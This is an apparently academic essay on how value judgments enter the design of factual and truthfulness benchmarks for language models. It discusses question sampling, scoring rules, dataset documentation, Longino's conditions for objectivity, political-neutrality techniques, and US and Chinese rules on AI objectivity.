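In the first design, a program picks two whole numbers below 10,000 at random and multiplies them. Nobody has to decide whether 4,871 × 236 is worth asking about, the notation is standard, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Such answers are unusually safe because, as Johnson explains, true premises guarantee a true conclusion in deduction, whereas an inference that goes beyond the evidence may always be wrong. A computer can still malfunction, but no view about how bad errors are would give anyone a reason to reject the answer 1,149,556.

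The maker of the dataset still had to choose which numbers to multiply. About 90% of the whole numbers from 1 to 9,999 have four digits, so roughly four in five questions multiply two four-digit numbers, and few resemble the arithmetic people do in a shop. Stopping at 10,000 because it is a round number is only a convention, but choosing smaller numbers to suit shoppers would be a practical value judgment. The maker also has to decide whether an answer with one wrong digit deserves partial credit.

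Theorems offer more variety. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from stated axioms, though a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one. A program could generate endless theorems, but most would be like "if 2 is even, then 2 is even or 3 is even". Mathematicians prefer theorems that are general or explain others, which is largely an epistemic preference.

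These reference answers are about as free of value judgments as answers can be. But they don't cover people, places or events, so a model that gets every multiplication right may still cite court cases that don't exist.

### A complete register

A dataset can ask for the atomic number of each of the 118 known chemical elements. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus, which is 105 for dubnium and doesn't depend on anyone's values.

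The element's name has a more political history. Soviet and American laboratories both claimed to have made element 105 first, and the Americans called it hahnium. In 1997 the international chemistry union settled on dubnium, after Dubna, the Russian town where the Soviet laboratory was. This Cold War dispute affected the wording of the question without changing its answer. It would matter more if the question were about who discovered the element, so the dataset maker's choice of which property to include matters even when the register is complete.

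Place names are harder. The US government called Alaska's highest mountain Denali from 2015 until January 2025, when President Trump ordered a return to Mount McKinley. Questions drawn at random from the government's register would use whichever name the government chose last. If a question asks for the official federal name, both sides can accept the answer, but they still disagree about what the name should be.

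Sampling from a register also gives a hamlet the same chance of selection as a capital city. Haas and colleagues complained that SimpleQA contained 119 founding dates of Colombian municipalities, but a dataset drawn from a register of those municipalities might consist entirely of such dates.

### What users ask

A company that draws questions from its own logs lets users decide which topics matter. It still has to choose whether to give equal weight to each message or to each user. It should also remove questions that identify private individuals, which is a moral decision and makes the sample less representative.

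The person who asked about paracetamol did not mention their age, weight or health. The maker can assume a healthy adult or say so in the question, but then it is no longer quite the question the user asked.

The answer also depends on the source. Britain's National Health Service advises most adults to take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours. In 2011 the maker of Tylenol, an American brand of the same drug, lowered the limit for its extra-strength tablets from 4 grams to 3 to reduce accidental overdoses. Toxicologists can measure how different doses affect the liver, but setting a limit also requires deciding how much pain relief to give up for a wider margin of safety. Two regulators could agree about all the measurements and still set different limits, so this is a bifurcation point. Adding "according to the National Health Service" removes it, but no longer answers the user's question about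 what dose is safe.

Scoring raises the same issue. An answer of 8 grams could lead to a fatal overdose, while an answer of 2 grams might leave someone in pain. A dataset maker who marks both as equally wrong has decided to ignore this difference in harm.

Of the five designs, this one gives the most direct evidence of how often a model misleads its users. It also relies most heavily on non-epistemic values, because people ask about things that affect their lives.

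### Items that opposed reviewers accept

Suppose supporters and opponents of abortion rights review each question, and the dataset keeps only those that both groups accept. Both can accept that the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, which the court's records confirm. But one group or the other would reject a question that asks when the court "allowed the killing of unborn children" or "recognised women's control over their own bodies". The review therefore removes loaded wording as well as disputed answers.

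This design applies Menon and Stegenga's test almost directly, but it cannot show why a reviewer objects. A reviewer who distrusts vaccine research could remove the well-supported finding that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, even if the objection comes from misreading the evidence rather than from different values.

Adding groups makes the dataset smaller. If each group objects to 10% of the items, and their objections are independent, two groups leave 81% of the items, five leave 59% and twenty leave 12%. Somebody has to decide which groups get a veto. If creationists who believe the Earth is a few thousand years old get one, the dataset loses the age of the Earth. The maker could admit only groups with a good record of following evidence, which is an epistemic standard, but the excluded groups would probably dispute how the maker judged their record.

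### Forecasts

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the question is written, so the maker cannot choose an answer they like, and a model cannot have memorised it. The question in the table needs more detail. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sometimes revises its figures, so the question should specify the first figure published. It should also name the bureau's definition of unemployment, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Alexandrova lists unemployment among the variables whose definitions presuppose value judgments, but people who prefer another definition can still agree on what the bureau published.

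The model answers with a probability. A common way to score it is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the model gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. A model therefore does best by reporting what it considers the true probability, and the maker doesn't have to set a penalty for guessing.

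But other rules also reward honest probabilities. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Suppose model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 99.9% on nine of ten questions and 0.1% on the other, while model B gives it 60% on all ten. A has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.16, but B has the better logarithmic score, 0.51 compared with 0.69. Choosing between the rules means deciding how bad it is to be almost certain and wrong, and the maker may base that decision on the harm such errors do.

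Johnson considers a similar defence of algorithms, that they might be value-free if they only assigned probabilities. She grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that most real programs go on to classify things or make decisions. Chatbots do this too, since someone who asks whether they can take another tablet usually wants a yes or a no. Good forecasting also doesn't guarantee truthfulness, because a model could predict unemployment well and still give false answers about the past.

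### From correct answers to truthfulness

Only the paracetamol answer clearly depends on how someone weighs one harm against another. Most of the remaining choices concern what to ask and how to count the answers. One could conclude that values in factual datasets are real but harmless, because the value-free ideal has always let researchers' values guide their choice of topic. Even philosophers who disagree about the ideal accept this. Menon and Stegenga call this influence uncontroversial, and Johnson sets it aside as irrelevant to her argument.

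For someone who uses a dataset as a list of facts, the deflationary position is largely right. But people who publish a truthfulness benchmark usually want to draw a further conclusion:

1. The reference answers are correct.
2. A model matched 80% of them.
3. Therefore, the model answered 80% of these questions correctly.
4. Therefore, it is more truthful than a model that scored 70%.

The third statement follows from the first two. The fourth follows only if we also assume that these questions, counted in this way, are a good basis for judging truthfulness. Other questions or weights could put a different model first, and rechecking the reference answers would not show which to use.

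Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which they call validity. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests in *Making Intelligence*. They argue that "intelligence" is a thick term, because it praises people as well as describing what they can do. One intelligence test has up to 15 tasks, such as defining words and repeating strings of digits. Psychologists defend such tests partly by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work. Because people value these outcomes, predicting them supports the claim that a test measures something important.

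"Truthful" is also a thick term. People use it to praise someone who tries not to mislead others, or to describe how often someone's statements are correct. A person who sincerely repeats a mistake is truthful in the first sense, though a benchmark would mark the answer wrong. Someone designing a test of truthfulness has to decide how much a model's ignorance should count against it, which depends partly on what people need from the model.

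Some psychologists try to avoid such decisions by defining intelligence statistically. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a hidden factor, *g*, to account for this shared variation. One could similarly define truthfulness as whatever accounts for the shared variation in models' scores on many factual datasets. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and that statistics alone cannot determine which abilities matter. The shared factor among factual datasets might also be little more than how much a model has memorised. It would leave out large differences in how a model performs on different datasets. Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, ranked much lower on MSQA than on SimpleQA.

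Values therefore enter the step to measured truthfulness, but they need not affect everything that follows. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a chatbot tells its nurses the wrong dose. Choosing that outcome is a practical and moral decision. Whether a benchmark predicts the outcome is then an empirical question. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li similarly think that values should guide which tasks researchers choose and what kind of validity they demand, but that researchers should then use only epistemic values to evaluate the results. This position is closer to the value-free ideal than their claim that benchmarks cannot be value-neutral might suggest.

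Their argument is less convincing where it relies on a benchmark's effects. They point out, for example, that a popular benchmark can attract money and researchers to the kinds of model that already do well on it, leaving other kinds further behind. This matters for deciding which research to fund. But almost any choice affects people, and those effects do not show that a moral judgment helped determine the test's results.

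### Johnson's argument from induction

Johnson's argument also applies to the step from correct answers to truthfulness. A model's answers to a thousand questions are evidence about its other answers only if we make assumptions, such as that it will do about as well on similar questions. The results are always compatible with more than one conclusion, and scientists narrow these down by preferring, for example, simple theories or ones that fit what they already accept. People usually call these preferences epistemic, but Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that they can bring in social values.

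One of her examples is Ambien, a sleeping drug that American regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences between men's and women's metabolism, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have taken. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson thinks the trial researchers' preference for simplicity reflected a society that treated men's bodies as the standard. A dataset that included the recommended dose in 2000 could have matched the label and still misled women.

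Social values may well explain why the mistake lasted so long, but it was also an ordinary scientific error that someone who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to correct. The example does not show that the evidence supported a single dose or two doses depending on a person's values.

In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg replies more generally. He agrees that data alone never determine what to conclude, but denies that the rest must come from moral or political values. Researchers can use assumptions they believe are true of their subject. For example, if a chemist believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, she can infer from a few samples of a salt how the rest will crystallise. And if nothing can ultimately justify such inferences, as sceptics argue, then moral values cannot justify them either. Sterkenburg still thinks that designing real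 learning algorithms inevitably involves practical judgments, so his disagreement is mostly with how Johnson reaches her conclusion.

A benchmark's maker can partly follow his advice. If she draws questions at random from a company's logs, statistical theory gives her good reason to think they resemble the rest of the logs. But she needs another reason to care about that company's users rather than, say, people who cannot afford the product.

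### Should dataset makers still aim for neutrality?

Whether anyone can build a completely value-free dataset is a separate question from whether the value-free ideal is worth pursuing. Brown argues in *For Values in Science* that the ideal is not worth pursuing, relying mainly on Douglas's version of the argument from inductive risk. Douglas argues that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable consequences of their errors, so moral values have a legitimate role in judging evidence.

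The argument applies only where somebody can foresee harm outside science. It gives no reason to consider morality when recording the atomic number of dubnium, but it does apply to claims about paracetamol. Like Hicks and colleagues, Brown thinks that hedging a claim doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide how cautious to be.

Menon and Stegenga defend the value-free ideal without claiming that a completely value-free science is possible or desirable. They compare the ideal to world peace, which may be unattainable even though disarmament is good. They conclude that scientists should "act as if science should be value-free". They give three reasons. Values have sometimes led scientists into serious error, as when the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics in favour of a theory he thought more consistent with Soviet principles. Public policy should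 reflect citizens' values and not those of a few experts. And the public may trust science less if it seems to depend on scientists' values.

Brown responds that the Soviet state's brutal repression of dissent was the real problem in Lysenko's case, and that evidence about public trust does not clearly support the third reason. He also thinks the advice undermines itself, because Menon and Stegenga allow exceptions for moral and practical reasons, so scientists would have to keep consulting their values to decide whether to avoid using them.

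That objection is weaker when people can adopt a rule in advance. A football league may hire neutral referees because it values fairness, but a referee doesn't need to think about fairness to see whether the ball crossed the line. Similarly, a dataset's maker might decide on moral grounds to name the source of every recommended dose, then copy what each source gives. Menon and Stegenga's advice works well here, but less well when the maker has to choose the source or suspects that its dose limit is dangerous. Brown is right that the maker should then think about what could happen to patients.

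### Errors, bias and relativism

Even if values help determine what goes into a dataset, some answers are still better than others, because people with different values can agree that a particular label is wrong. Suppose the probability that reasonable people require before accepting a claim as true ranges from 50% to 99%. If a dataset labels a claim true when the evidence makes it 20% likely, they can all agree that the label is wrong. They can reasonably disagree about the label only if the claim's probability is between 50% and 99%. If a dataset gives both 1960 and 1968 as the start of the same event, at least one date must be wrong, whatever anyone thinks of the choice of events.

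In *Inductive risk*, Dressel distinguishes two worries behind the value-free ideal. One is wishful thinking, or concluding that something is true because it would be good if it were. The other is that scientists will impose their values on people who rely on their findings. A dataset maker who includes paracetamol because overdoses are dangerous does neither. Raising the limit to 6 grams because patients would like more pain relief, without new evidence of safety, would be wishful thinking. Presenting a cautious 3-gram limit as plain fact involves no wishful thinking, but it imposes the maker's judgment about risk on patients who might have chosen differently.

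"Value-laden" and "biased" also mean different things. Brown describes a dispute in which the philosopher Robert Hudson argued that values inevitably lead to bias, while Heather Douglas and Kevin Elliott accused him of confusing the two. Statisticians define the bias of an estimate as

bias = average estimate − true value,

where the average is over many samples drawn in the same way. The formula cannot be used until somebody has said what the estimate is an estimate of. Suppose a model would answer 60% of all the questions in a place-name register correctly, but 85% of the questions its users ask. A random sample from the register gives an unbiased estimate of the first figure. As an estimate of the second, it is 25 percentage points too low. Values may guide the choice between these targets, but the size of the error is a matter of fact.

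A dataset can also be biased without any value judgment. If faulty software drops every name with an accented letter, the dataset will leave out many places in Poland and Vietnam, though nobody wanted to exclude them. Conversely, a clinic may test a chatbot only on questions from its own patients because it cares most about those patients. That choice is a value judgment, but if the clinic samples the questions fairly, it can still get an unbiased estimate of how often the chatbot answers those patients correctly.

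## Alternatives to claiming neutrality

Instead of claiming neutrality, dataset makers can document their choices, publish several scores, accept several answers, or invite people with other values to object. For example, a clinic that tests a chatbot on its own patients' questions can tell readers whose questions it used, so they can decide whether the result applies to them. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese governments' rules for AI both include demands for objectivity.

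### Documenting a dataset

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a document describing its test results and recommended uses. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the datasheet has over fifty questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses and maintenance. The dataset's makers must explain, for example, on whose behalf they built it and whether it is a sample of something larger. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman also proposed data statements in 2018, which concentrate on language. They describe the varieties of language in a dataset and the people who produced it.

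A datasheet for SimpleQA could give the number of questions OpenAI dropped because its trainers disagreed, and a data statement could describe the trainers. Neither would necessarily have revealed the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, because a dataset's makers can document only what they have noticed. A third format, the Dataset Nutrition Label, consists of statistics about the data, and a count of questions by country would have made the problem obvious.

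Many researchers cite datasheets, but fewer complete them. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, had the least text. Value judgments would mostly belong there.

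There is less evidence about whether documentation changes what people do. In a small 2021 study by Karen Boyd, engineers who received a datasheet were more likely to notice ethical problems in a training dataset. Acting on a problem at work is harder than noticing one in a study, because the engineer may have no other dataset to use.

Another obstacle is the effort of writing datasheets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes datasheets for three popular datasets made by other people, but uses a shorter format for the rest because writing many more datasheets was not feasible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that registries reject training datasets without datasheets. This would increase the number of datasheets, but people who write them only to meet a registry's requirement may not write them well.

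The main objection to disclosure is that it leaves the data unchanged. Even an excellent datasheet does not make a model trained on slanted data any less slanted, and the model's users will never read the datasheet. This is true, but another developer might read it and choose different data.

### Publishing several scores

A benchmark's makers can publish a score for each group of questions, or the overall score under several weightings. *DSAEval*, for example, compares models under 66 weightings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses its lead only when code is given a great deal of weight. A benchmark covering many countries could report a score under each standard of fair coverage.

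Many readers want a single number, and they will probably quote whichever one comes first. A dataset's makers can report that number with a range from the lowest group score to the highest, since any weighted average lies between them. For example, a model that scores 40% on medicine and 90% on law averages between 40% and 90% however the two subjects are weighted. A wide range shows that the average depends heavily on the weights.

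Separate scores also give developers more results to choose from. If two equally good models are tested in ten subjects, with no ties, one of them will lead in all ten only about 0.2% of the time (2 × (1/2)¹⁰), so each developer can almost always advertise a subject in which its model came first. Small groups of questions make this worse, because a score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

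Dataset makers can limit the risk of choosing groups and weights that favor a particular model by fixing both before testing any models. If they also publish each model's result on every question, critics can calculate unfavorable averages that a developer might leave out.

### Accepting several answers

For a disputed fact, a dataset can list several reference answers and the source of each. Its makers then have to decide how to score a reply that gives only one of them. For example, a model might answer "the Philippines" to "Which country claims Loaita Cay?" when the accepted answers are China, Vietnam and the Philippines.

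- If any accepted answer is enough, the model gets full marks, and it learns nothing about the dispute if developers train it on that score.
- If the score is the share of accepted answers it gives, it gets one third. A model could then do well by listing every country in Asia, so the rule should also penalise wrong answers.
- *AmbigQA* used an F-score, which combines the share of accepted answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are accepted. A model that names the three claimants and adds Malaysia scores 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 86%.

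A stricter rule would give credit only when the model attributes each answer to its source. This rule is best for users, who need to know that the answer "Vietnam" is Vietnam's position, but it makes grading harder.

Accepting several answers can correct scoring errors. For example, the acceptable ranges in SimpleQA Verified raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. But those answers differed only slightly, and nobody had a political interest in them.

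In political or scientific disputes, a list of views may give false claims equal standing. Journalists made this mistake with global warming. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on the subject in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it. For much of that time, most climate scientists had accepted that humans were contributing.

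A dataset could list several answers only when the evidence doesn't settle a question, such as who owns Loaita Cay, and give a single answer when it does, such as whether the Holocaust happened. Someone would still have to decide which questions are settled.

A dataset can also show how much support each answer has. Derek Koehler tested something similar in 2016 by telling people how many economists on a panel agreed with various claims. People who also read a comment from one economist on each side were less able to tell claims with a strong consensus from claims without one, even though they had seen the numbers. A dataset that trains models to report a fringe view beside a well-supported one may therefore mislead users, even if it accurately reports the support for each.

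### Longino's four conditions

A single team choosing the accepted answers may share blind spots that no scoring rule will correct. Helen Longino, the philosopher whose work influenced Johnson, thinks that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. People rarely notice assumptions that they share with everyone around them, so they need critics who do not share them. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she set out four conditions that a community must meet for such criticism to work:

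1. It has recognised places for criticism.
2. Its members change their views in response to criticism over time.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, "tempered" by differences in knowledge and ability. Political or economic power must not decide whose views prevail.

A benchmark team could meet the first condition by giving each question a public page where anyone can object. To meet the second, it would have to answer objections, correct the dataset, and recalculate old scores. TruthfulQA did part of this by releasing a new version after Alex Turner exposed its flaws. To meet the third, the team could publish its rules for when two sources count as independent and when a dispute deserves two answers.

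The fourth condition is the hardest. If a local historian in Sonsón disputes the town's founding date, the team should judge her objection by her archive records, not by whether she works for an AI company or writes in English. The team may have to pay people to take part, because those with the most reason to object often have little time to do so.

Some evidence from Wikipedia supports Longino. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, by Feng Shi and colleagues (2019), estimated editors' political leanings from the articles they had worked on. Articles whose editors had more varied leanings tended to be of higher quality, including on subjects other than politics. The study didn't assign editors to articles at random, so good articles may also have attracted more varied editors.

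Critics can abuse an open process. A Holocaust denier could object to every question about the Second World War, and the team would seem obliged to consider each objection. But the second condition applies to critics too, so someone who repeats a refuted objection without responding to the refutation is not taking part in criticism in Longino's sense. The team can publish its answer once and refer to it afterwards.

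If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, they will end up in training data, and models will score well by memorising them. The team could publish some of the questions and let outside reviewers with different views see the rest in private. This weakens the first condition, since the team chooses the reviewers, but it is better than keeping everything secret.

### Approximating political neutrality

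Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers should give up on complete political neutrality and try to approximate it instead. They think complete neutrality is impossible because moderate views are also political positions, and because staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. Their argument is convincing about questions such as how much to spend on schools, but it has little bearing on undisputed facts such as the atomic number of dubnium.

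They propose eight techniques, each with a cost.

| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not get information they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead | Users may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
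| Output transparency | The model labels a biased response as biased | The response can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users alike | Responses are less personal |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leanings | It may reinforce their biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different biases | Some models may spread misinformation |

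Several of these approaches have counterparts in datasets. OpenAI used a kind of refusal when it dropped questions on which its trainers disagreed. Accepting several answers is a form of reasonable pluralism, and a datasheet is a form of system transparency. To make system transparency easier for users, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings by subject and describe where they might come from. But they acknowledge that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

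They also tested which techniques models used. They chose the type of response they wanted for each kind of question, such as a direct answer to "Where can I vote?" and several viewpoints on a political opinion. GPT-4o matched these choices most closely overall. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political questions and answered 88.6% of the voting questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious, and gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer.

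GPT-4o also classified all the responses, including its own, and matched human judgments 75% of the time on a small sample, so its lead is weak evidence. Under Fisher and colleagues' answer key, models should take a side on human rights but not on most political questions. Many people would agree, but this is a moral judgment, which the researchers acknowledge by calling their choices subjective. Even to test for approximate neutrality, somebody has to decide where neutrality is appropriate.

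### The American order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed that July, limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

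The second principle is less strict than its name suggests. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's responses unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer can meet this part by disclosing its judgments, for example in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Because nobody intended the left-leaning slant that Fulay and colleagues found in models trained on facts, the ban would not cover it, though the broader demand for nonpartisan tools might.

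The White House budget office explained how agencies should apply the order in a December 2025 memo by its director, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary card for the model, the system or the data
- resources for users
- a way for users to report responses that break the principles

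Agencies may also ask for more, such as results from tests that compare responses to paired political prompts. A vendor that supplies a card for its model may not have to document any dataset. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, then wrote a standard contract clause. Software companies objected to its June 2026 draft, and the final version is milder. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires vendors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The models must still acknowledge uncertainty, and the government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited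 ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from the usual regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A day later, the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

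Supporters argue that a government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order's clearest example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. There is also decent evidence that newer models favour one side in political arguments. *The Washington Post* tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only right-leaning arguments. These results don't show that the models get facts wrong.

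The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, objected in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) that words like "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to turn into technical measures. It also complained that the draft let the government test models on benchmarks without disclosing their data and methods unless it acted against the vendor. This lack of disclosure is a serious fault by Longino's third condition, because people cannot criticise the standard being applied if they cannot see it.

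Others fear political misuse. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the milder clause reduced the room for political pressure but still left some. The fear is reasonable, since the order names only one ideology. When Trump signed it, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

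### China's rules on training data

China regulates chatbots offered to the public, whoever buys them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 7 requires companies to use lawful sources and to take effective measures to increase the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. An earlier draft required companies to guarantee these qualities, but regulators softened the wording, much as the GSA did. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system.

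Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains what to check. A company must not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. People must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, of which at least 96% must be free of all 31 listed risks. Eight of these risks concern core socialist values, while only two concern inaccurate or unreliable content. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

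Chinese companies therefore get the checklist and numerical target that American vendors asked for. A defender could add that any government may enforce its own laws on products sold to its citizens. The strongest criticism is that the rules combine accuracy with a political standard and don't explain what to do when the two conflict. An accurate account of soldiers killing protesters in Beijing in June 1989 could count as a risk, and removing it would raise the dataset's pass rate but make the dataset less truthful. Companies can't have their models refuse all sensitive questions, because the document also limits refusals on a set of acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system and history.

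Neither the Chinese nor the American rules settle most of the choices in making a factual dataset. A vendor in either country can decide how many questions to include about Nigeria, how to word them, and how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. The Chinese rules restrict sources and subjects more than the American ones do. The American demand that models acknowledge uncertainty affects reference answers, because a dataset that gives one answer to a disputed question trains a model to answer without acknowledging the dispute. But the vendor still decides which sources are "reliable", and therefore which questions count as uncertain.

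### One question under each approach

Suppose a trainer writes the question "How many people did the Chernobyl disaster kill?" with the answer 31. This was the Soviet government's official toll, which covers only early deaths. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. In 2006 Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 deaths, using a much larger population.

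| Approach | Question and reference answer | What is gained | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Unchanged, but the datasheet explains that death tolls are official counts of early deaths | Developers can see what 31 means | A model trained on the entry still answers "31" |
| Separate scores | Unchanged, but scored in a group of disaster death tolls | Weak performance on death tolls becomes visible | The answer is still incomplete |
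| Several answers | 31 early deaths (Soviet government); up to 4,000 eventual deaths (Chernobyl Forum) | Users learn why the figures differ | Grading is harder, and somebody must decide whether to add 93,000 |
| Open criticism | After objections: "How many people died of acute radiation sickness in 1986 because of Chernobyl?" 28 | Critics on all sides can accept the answer | The question no longer covers later cancers |
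| Refusal | The maker drops the question | The dataset teaches no misleading figure | Users will still ask |
| American rules | The original question, with a response that acknowledges conflicting estimates | The model admits uncertainty | The vendor decides which estimates are reliable |
| Chinese rules | Unchanged, after checks for unlawful sources and listed risks | The dataset complies with the law | The checks may not reveal that 31 covers only early deaths |

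I would accept several answers, because the person asking probably wants to know about cancer as well as the explosion. The two larger figures are predictions that depend on assumptions about how many cancers small doses of radiation cause. Researchers cannot check the predictions by counting deaths, since the extra deaths would be hard to find among the millions of people who die of cancer anyway. A dataset maker who lists 4,000 but leaves out 93,000 should give the reason in the datasheet.
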